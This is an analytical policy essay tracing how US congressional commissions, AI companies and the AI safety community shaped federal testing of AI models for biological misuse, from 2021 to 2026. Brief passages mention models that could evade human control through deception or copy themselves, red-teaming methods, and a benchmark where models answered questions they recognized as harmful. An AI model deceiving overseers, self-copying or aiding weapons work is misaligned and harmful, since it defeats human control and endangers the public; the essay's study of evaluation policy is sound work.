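There is good evidence of whom the commission consulted in government before January 2024, the period that matters more. NSCEB listed the federal offices that its staff contacted between May and November 2023. These included the military's program office for chemical, biological and nuclear defense, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the CIA, the FBI, the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, NIST, and the National Security Council. The commission gave only totals for companies, universities and think tanks, so the list does not show how often it met AI developers or safety researchers.

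The commission also paid for scientific advice. The National Academies disclosed that a member of a panel on one of these advisory projects worked for In-Q-Tel, as did one of the commissioners, though in a different unit. Institutions ordinarily handle such overlap by disclosing it, and these disclosures are more useful to readers than lists of who once worked with whom.

Kimberly Ma, a member of the commission's staff, is in the 2026 class of a biosecurity fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (*Center announces fellows accepted to 2026 ELBI class*). She joined the fellowship after the commission had published its main recommendations, so it was not a source for them.

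### Fears that did not come from AI safety

China's interest in genetic data worried people in Congress and the counterintelligence agencies for reasons unrelated to chatbots. With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, helped Representatives Seth Moulton and Mike Gallagher establish the biotechnology commission. The group's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB)* warns that adversaries could use Americans' biological data to develop weapons. Zeena Nisar, a policy adviser at the commission, came to the subject through the same concern. In a profile for the TechCongress fellowship, *Meet the June 2022 Fellows*, she wrote that unrestricted flows of genomic data could endanger the bioeconomy, national security and privacy. She was also a fellow of Schmidt's project, according to *Zeena Nisar*, from Georgetown's McCourt School.

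The AI commission's fears had a similar source. Elsa Kania, a specialist in the Chinese military, was among its outside contributors. In August 2019 she and Wilson VornDick published an article in *Defense One* on how China's armed forces were thinking about biotechnology, noting that a Chinese military textbook had discussed genetic attacks on particular ethnic groups. The AI commission gave almost the same warning in its final report of March 2021, writing that AI might help someone target people with a particular genetic profile. The biotechnology commission later cited the article. The AI commissioners gave no source for their warning, so nobody can prove that it came from Kania, but the article matches it more closely than anything the AI safety community was publishing about extinction. The article also came out before the pandemic, and the pandemic probably explains when the commissioners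 took up biology better than it explains what they feared.

Government scientists had also been combining computing with biodefense for years. Under Matheny, IARPA began Fun GCAT, a program to write software for assessing whether a DNA sequence could pose a threat. This work used computers to defend against dangerous biology and did not examine whether a computer program could help an attacker. Matheny's involvement means that even this program was not entirely separate from AI safety ideas, though screening DNA was a long-established goal in biodefense.

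People also moved from biodefense into work on AI. Beth Cameron twice helped to set up and lead the White House office for global health security and biodefense, and had created biological and chemical security programs in the Defense and State departments. According to her National Academies biography, she now belongs to NTI's forum on AI and biology and sits on Horizon's advisory board. She was not a member of either commission. Some people now in organizations with AI safety funding, like Cameron, had feared biological attacks long before those organizations took up AI.

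The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the founding institutions of the AI safety community, was also working on the link. John O'Brien studied the implications of AI for biosecurity there, and in 2020 he and a colleague published a paper on the convergence of the two fields. He then went to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, according to NCMBC's *John T. (J.T.) O'Brien*. That commission is a private body, easily confused with the two that Congress created, so his move is not evidence about either of them. But his paper discussed the danger before the AI commission published its warning in 2021, so the date of the warning cannot show that the commission thought of the danger first.

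### People, money and conclusions

The commissions and the AI safety community shared only a few people. Matheny is the clearest case, because he helped direct the AI commission. Puglisi, Ding and the Horizon alumni had looser connections. Most of the other people whose careers are on record came from Congress, the military, the intelligence agencies, universities and industry. The few shared people could have carried ideas into the commissions, but drafts, minutes or testimony would be needed to show that they did.

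Congress paid for both commissions, while Open Philanthropy paid for part of the research around them and for some of the fellows who worked in and near them. This gave Open Philanthropy influence, because a small staff with little time relies on existing research. When the biotechnology commission's staff wrote about misuse in January 2024, most of the research organizations they cited had received money from Open Philanthropy. Without that money, the staff would probably have had fewer studies to choose from, though NTI and RAND would still have existed.

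There is least evidence that the commission shared outside researchers' conclusions. Its staff thought that chatbots added little to the danger in 2024, and worried that slow assessments would hold back industry. Hopkins and colleagues wanted compulsory tests before release, and argued that protecting the public should come before competition with China. NTI was one of the organizations behind their letter, and the staff had just cited an NTI report for a reassuring point. The staff evidently read outside work without adopting its recommendations.

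The AI commission had asked what rivals might do with AI and biology. The biotechnology commission's staff, like the outside researchers, asked how much a particular model helped a particular user. The staff could have come to that question on their own after ChatGPT, since it is an obvious one to ask about a chatbot that answers science questions. But they took their framework from CSET and their only experiment from RAND, and their fourth paper cited the executive order. Their fears about pathogens and China have a long history outside AI safety, but every document they cited about measuring the risk from chatbots dates from 2023 or January 2024, when AI companies and safety researchers were already pressing the issue.

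Titus best illustrates how the two traditions met. He had been the Pentagon's assistant director for biotechnology. In August 2023, while a commissioner, he posted a paper on "violet teaming" with Adam Russell, who had managed research programs for the defense and intelligence agencies. They proposed that the people who attack an AI system to find its weaknesses should work with those who build its defenses, and they applied the idea to the biological risks of AI. They wrote that the approach had emerged from AI safety research.

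## Who ordered the first government tests, and how much later the commissions' route would have been

In January 2024, the biotechnology commission's staff suggested an independent group to assess AI models. By then, AI companies had been testing their own models for biological misuse for more than a year, and President Biden had assigned work on the problem to four federal departments. Nothing in the public record credits either commission with starting any of this. The dates allow a rough estimate of how long the government would have taken if the commissions had been its only source for the idea.

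### The companies test first

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which replaced the model behind the first ChatGPT, in August 2022 and spent about half a year testing it before release. More than 50 outside experts took part, including biosecurity specialists. The company concluded that GPT-4 could not by itself enable someone to make a biological weapon, but that it could change what information a would-be attacker could find. When testing began, ChatGPT was three months from public release, the AI commission had been closed for ten months, and congressional leaders had not yet filled the last four seats on the biotechnology commission.

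Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees largely out of concern about safety, ran its own study in 2023. It spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts and worked with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had earlier assessed risky virus research for the federal government. That spring Gryphon's co-founder, Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on the answers he had got from Anthropic's chatbot. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could let many more people carry out a large biological attack.

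Anthropic commissioned the study, so the AI safety community can fairly take credit for it. But Casagrande came from arms control, and his credentials would have impressed any defense official. The White House might have listened just as closely if he had found the same thing while working for the Pentagon, though there is no sign that the Pentagon had asked him to look.

### The White House commitments and the executive order

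On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test new models before release, including for biosecurity risks. The promise was voluntary, and at least two of the seven were already doing what they promised. The published text mentions neither commission.

Biden's executive order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed on October 30. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for the national defense. Companies building the most powerful models had to give the government the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on how to test, they had to report the results of "any" testing they had done on whether a model made it easier for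 non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The order did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had run none had nothing to report.

The order's definition of a dangerous model is a clue to who influenced the order. A model qualified if it could substantially help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Neither commission had proposed testing commercial models for deception or self-copying, which are among the AI safety community's oldest worries. The biological item could as easily have come from security officials, but it appears beside concerns that only that community had been pressing.

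The President divided the work on biology among four departments. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, would write guidance for auditing harmful capabilities, with biosecurity as a named focus. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether a model's output could amount to a nuclear, chemical or biological threat, and the tools had to allow for what models would soon be able to do. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make such weapons, and to advise on whether the government should require safety evaluations. The Defense Department only had to sign a contract, within 120 days, for a study by the National Academies. CSET, the Georgetown center, described both the Homeland Security and Defense tasks as efforts to understand the risk better, but of the two departments,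 only Homeland Security had to consult AI laboratories and outside evaluators about what models could do.

Homeland Security issued a fact sheet on its findings in April 2024 and released the report in June, according to a list in the Center for Health Security's *AIxBio*. The list has 15 useful documents on AI and biology from governments and international bodies. Only one of them, the biotechnology commission's fourth staff paper, comes from either commission.

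The order's section on safety and security names neither commission. Presidents rarely credit sources in their orders, so this omission proves little by itself, but Biden did acknowledge other forerunners, including NIST's framework for managing AI risks and his own administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The order's closest link to the defense act is its definition of "artificial intelligence", which comes from the civilian AI program in the act for fiscal year 2021. That program had also led to NIST's risk framework. The order therefore built on something Congress had done through a defense bill before chatbots became popular, which supports the continuity argument but is not a sign of the AI commission's influence.

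### The testing center and the 2024 memorandum

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute at NIST, as the federal AI testing center was first called. In August 2024 the center reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for making the results public and did not cover every leading company.

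That November the center and its British counterpart published the results of their joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluation covered biology and cyber attacks, and NIST lists it as a pre-deployment test. These appear to be the first published results of a federal test of a privately owned model for biological capabilities, and they came just under 13 months after the order.

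A month before the result appeared, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It divided the testing of AI models among the agencies and treated biology differently from other dangers.

| Danger | Who would test | What the agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, classified tests | National Security Agency | Develop the ability to test within 120 days |
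| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Seek the ability to test within 120 days, and complete first evaluations of a model within 180 |
| Biological and chemical weapons, unclassified tests | Federal AI testing center | Pursue tests of at least two models within 180 days, if companies agreed |
| Biological and chemical weapons, classified tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the testing center, with Defense consulted | Draw up a roadmap within 210 days, and start a pilot project at Energy within 270 |

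Agencies had about four months to get ready for classified testing of cyber and nuclear dangers, but seven months to write a plan for biology. The reason is probably partly legal and diplomatic. The memorandum told the planners to make sure that nobody could misconstrue evaluations and simulations as work on offensive weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention bans. The Defense Department would have found that assurance hardest to give, which may be why it had only a consulting role. If so, a defense route to classified biological testing would have been slow even if officials had wanted it.

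Biden also kept dangerous-capability evaluation separate from reliability testing. Agencies would continue to evaluate the systems they were thinking of buying. The testing center would examine companies' models for what someone else might do with them, and would not evaluate systems for national security use.

The executive order had told the President's advisers to prepare the memorandum. Its sections on promoting American AI and managing its risks name neither commission. Its language would have suited either of them, however, because it warns of losing ground to "strategic competitors" and presents testing as a way to preserve American leadership. Officials with a rivalry in mind could evidently put biological tests of private models into a security document, but they did so a year after the order, when the center was already running.

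### The center after 2025

President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The testing center survived and was renamed that June. In announcing the new name, the Department of Commerce quoted Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But Lutnick kept the center as the companies' main contact for testing, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would remain part of NIST. The center would also still evaluate biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

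The center's published work has since moved toward rivalry and procurement. It evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST also lists an agreement to support the evaluation of AI with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. In late May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organizations that works with it on AI, which will now concentrate on "innovation and adoption" (The National, 2026). The rivalry argument would predict these choices from a center that had lost its original sponsors. But the center may have tested American models for biological misuse without publishing the results, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

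By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent director. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and that its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, had also urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

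The most recent public sign of work on weapons is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center and released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tried it on about 30 leading models, which averaged around 50 percent, with the best at about 67. Models that recognized a question as potentially harmful usually answered it anyway. Scale said it wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a chatbot, but the question set has no human participants, so it measures only what a model knows and how readily it answers.

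The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, found that no federal law gave any agency broad powers to regulate AI, in biology or elsewhere. Senators had proposed that NIST set standards for biological data and develop evaluation tools, and one bill would guard against the use of AI to develop biological and other weapons. A White House policy of November 5 applies at a later stage, the purchase of synthetic DNA. It requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers that check orders and customers. Most of the duties fall on the suppliers and their customers, and the policy does not necessarily place any on the developers of AI models.

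Three years after the executive order, companies that build chatbots still have no general federal duty to test them for biological misuse. An August 2026 Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues has a section on "critical gaps" in handling the biological risks of general-purpose models and an appendix on the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the lapsed reporting requirement.

### What the Pentagon tested on its own

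The Defense Department was working on chatbots while other departments worked on biological misuse. In August 2023, before the executive order, it set up a task force called Lima to decide how the armed forces should use generative AI. In February 2024 its chief AI office hired Scale AI to build ways of evaluating language models for military work, such as organizing the findings from reports on past operations. Scale had the skills for both this reliability testing and its later work with the NIST center on dangerous knowledge of chemistry, but the two customers asked for different things.

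The department tested AI in medicine, a field close to biology, in a pilot that it finished around the start of 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the military's medical system looked for faults in three popular language models, which the department was considering for summarizing doctors' notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The department called this red teaming, but the participants checked whether a chatbot would serve patients well, not whether it could help someone make people ill.

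Cyber attacks are a different case. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service described in July. The order gave the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and several other offices 60 days to devise a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, which would determine the models the government counted as "covered". Companies could volunteer these models for a government examination of up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

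The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. A month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still not public.

This is the best evidence that a security establishment with little sympathy for the AI safety community will set up dangerous-capability evaluations of private models. It refutes any version of the rivalry argument in which such officials test only what they buy. But the standard for deciding which models are covered measures hacking ability, so a model that could greatly help a poisoner but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The agencies chose the danger that threatened their own networks, had already produced incidents, and fell within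 the National Security Agency's expertise. The Service noted that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's rescinded order, so the cyber tests of 2026 do not show what officials would have devised without a precedent.

### The study that the Pentagon paid for

The Defense Department's main contribution on biological misuse was the study that Biden had told it to commission. The National Academies released the study, which dealt mainly with biological design tools, in March 2025. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the news release, summarized the findings. Existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. They had limited ability to modify a known pathogen into something that could cause an epidemic. None could design a completely new virus, and no known data could train a tool to do so.

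One of the four biosecurity recommendations in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) asks the Defense Department and the testing center for an "if-then" strategy. The other three concern research on infectious agents, medical countermeasures and a public-private partnership for emergencies. Under the if-then strategy, officials would list worrying data or model abilities in advance and look more closely when any of them appeared. For example, if researchers collected good data linking viral genes to the severity of disease, evaluators would check whether models could now predict or design that severity. The committee suggested that evaluators could test tools in a sandbox similar to the one the biotechnology commission had persuaded Congress to create.

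This is in effect a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the committee wanted Defense to be one of the two bodies running it. The Pentagon should not get credit for the idea, though, because the White House ordered the study, chose its questions and set the deadline for the contract. The committee observed that its recommendations resembled efforts already under way through the order and the memorandum. The study does suggest that a defense department given the right question would have received a sensible answer about 16 months later.

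The committee also reported a drawback of such safeguards. Researchers working on an mpox vaccine lost several weeks because the developers of AlphaFold 3 had blocked its use for certain viruses. The committee's more reassuring findings were soon in doubt. By October 2026 RAND was citing experiments in which AI models had designed entirely new viruses, of a kind that infect bacteria and not people. One of the committee's own examples of a trigger was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself. An agency that had adopted the if-then strategy in 2025 would have had to start asking whether a model had met that trigger within about a year and a half.

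### A private biodefense commission as a comparison

The two congressional commissions covered broad subjects and spent little time on biological weapons. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private body of former senior officials and legislators, has worked on little else since 2014. Its record gives some idea of how quickly people in biodefense would have turned to testing AI models without being ordered to.

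In January 2021 the commission published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, which set out 15 technology priorities for ending pandemics, not including AI. On April 17, 2024, the commission issued *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, with 36 recommendations and 185 proposed actions. The report opens with an imagined congressional hearing held after terrorists or a hostile state have attacked American cities with a modified virus. The fictional chair blames poor intelligence, late detection, thin stockpiles and neglect of public health, but never mentions AI. Eight days before the report came out, Hopkins and colleagues had asked the biotechnology commission to support mandatory testing of powerful models.

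AI became the commission's sixteenth priority in July 2026, after a public meeting in June. This was about 43 months after ChatGPT appeared and nearly three years after the executive order. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the commission asked for secure facilities to red-team and evaluate models before deployment, and for repeatable uplift trials. It also complained that no federal rule required developers to evaluate biological risk before release.

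The evidence in the brief is uneven. The commissioners wrote that controlled trials had shown people with modest scientific backgrounds producing much stronger plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a leading model, but they gave no source. To support their call for uplift trials, they cite a test of how well models answer virology questions. That test compares models with expert virologists, but it does not measure how much better people do with a model's help. The commission had long experience of the subject and could have made a stronger case.

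Its seven endnotes cite neither congressional commission. They cite three OpenAI publications, an open letter that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed with others, and a 2025 paper on DNA screening that the former AI commissioner Eric Horvitz co-wrote. They also cite the 2020 paper by John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson. O'Brien, one of the first people to write about the subject, was on the commission's staff by April 2024, but the commission took more than two years to make the subject a priority.

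The comparison is imperfect because the commission was not isolated from the AI safety community. The Atlantic Council, the think tank that now houses it, describes it as privately funded, and Open Philanthropy has been among its donors. The 2024 blueprint thanks two members of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Chris Bakerlee, for their help. If anything, those connections should have brought AI onto the commission's list of technology priorities sooner. But such a list is a place to ask for investment, and the commissioners may have thought that the White House was already handling the testing of models. Others from the same tradition, such as those at the Johns Hopkins center, took up the issue 27 months earlier, so biodefense experience alone does not determine when a group would have done so.

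### Two scenarios for the delay

The delay is best measured from November 2024, when the testing center published results, because earlier dates mark only promises and instructions. The federal government took about 13 months to go from an instruction to that published biological test of a company's model, which is the only available figure for how long the process takes.

The biotechnology commission was slow by that standard. Its staff published their option for an independent group under NIST 25 months after Congress created the commission in December 2021, and three months after the executive order. The table assumes that Congress acted in the next annual defense act and that the first test came 13 months after the President signed the act. The last column doubles the time for the work.

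| Scenario | Defense act signed | First test after 13 months | Difference from November 2024 | First test after 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress acts at once on the AI commission's 2021 warning | December 2021 | January 2023 | 22 months earlier | February 2024 |
| Congress enacts the staff's 2024 option | December 2024 | January 2026 | 14 months later | February 2027 |

In the first scenario, the government would have acted almost two years earlier than it did. That scenario requires Congress to order tests for biological misuse, which the AI commission never asked for. Legislators would have had to come up with the idea themselves, extend it to privately owned models and persuade companies to take part, all within ten months and before most legislators had used a chatbot. Congress responded to worries about biotechnology in the defense act of December 2021 by creating the biotechnology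 commission.

An early start could also have backfired, because evaluators who tested the chatbots of January 2023 would probably have found little to worry about, and a program that reports no danger in its first year is easy to cut.

The 2024 option is the more realistic scenario, but much would still have had to go right. The commissioners would have had to adopt the idea, one of eleven their staff had listed, and Congress would have had to pass it within the year. Congress did that with the commission's May 2024 proposals, but those stayed within the work of the military and intelligence agencies, while this one would have gone through the Commerce Department. The independent group would have had to choose testing over reviewing documents, and companies would have had to submit their models without being required to. Even then, the government's first result would have come in January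 2026, eight months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution against biological misuse, so officials would have learned of the danger from the company.

Thirteen months is an optimistic building time for the second scenario. NIST began with companies that had already promised to cooperate and had been testing for a year, and it could work with a British institute that had started at the same time. To lead its safety work, it hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded one of the first organizations to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Without the AI safety community, NIST would have lacked most of that help. The 26-month column is therefore probably closer to the truth for that scenario, with a delay of 27 months.

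These figures all describe a route through Congress. The executive branch can move faster, and the cyber framework of 2026 took about two months from order to completion. Security officials who had seen an alarming demonstration in biology might have acted as quickly. The delay therefore depends on who would have produced that demonstration and when. In 2023, companies and outside researchers were producing them.

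### Why ChatGPT and borrowed ideas blur the estimate

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shifted attention across Washington, including among people in the AI safety community who had been warning about advanced AI for years. Measuring the biotechnology commission's delay from the December 2021 statute therefore includes nearly a year in which few officials would have thought of testing a chatbot. The White House commitments came about eight months after ChatGPT's release and the executive order 11 months after. The commission's staff option came at 14 months, only slightly later than the order.

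The commission was also slow because congressional leaders took about a year to fill its seats. It held its first official meeting 16 months after the statute, and its staff published their option nine months later. If Congress had kept to its own 45-day limit for appointments, the commission would have had a staff in place when ChatGPT appeared, and might have written about testing before the President did. The late appointments could account for most of the three-month gap.

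But the staff's date is only useful if the idea was their own. They wrote the option after reading the executive order, and they drew on a framework from CSET and an experiment from RAND, both of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Without those sources, they might have written the same paper a few months later, or one about data and supercomputers that had no option for testing. In that case, 14 months would be the minimum delay to expect from the commission, and the actual delay could be several years.

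The executive order might also have made the commission less ambitious. The commissioners wrote in December 2023 that other parts of the government had already studied the promise and risks of AI in depth, and with limited time they had little reason to repeat work that the President had just assigned to four departments. Without the order, they might have seen a gap and asked for tests more firmly. The order probably gave the staff their idea, but it may also have persuaded the commissioners that they could leave the testing to others. We cannot tell from the dates which effect was larger.
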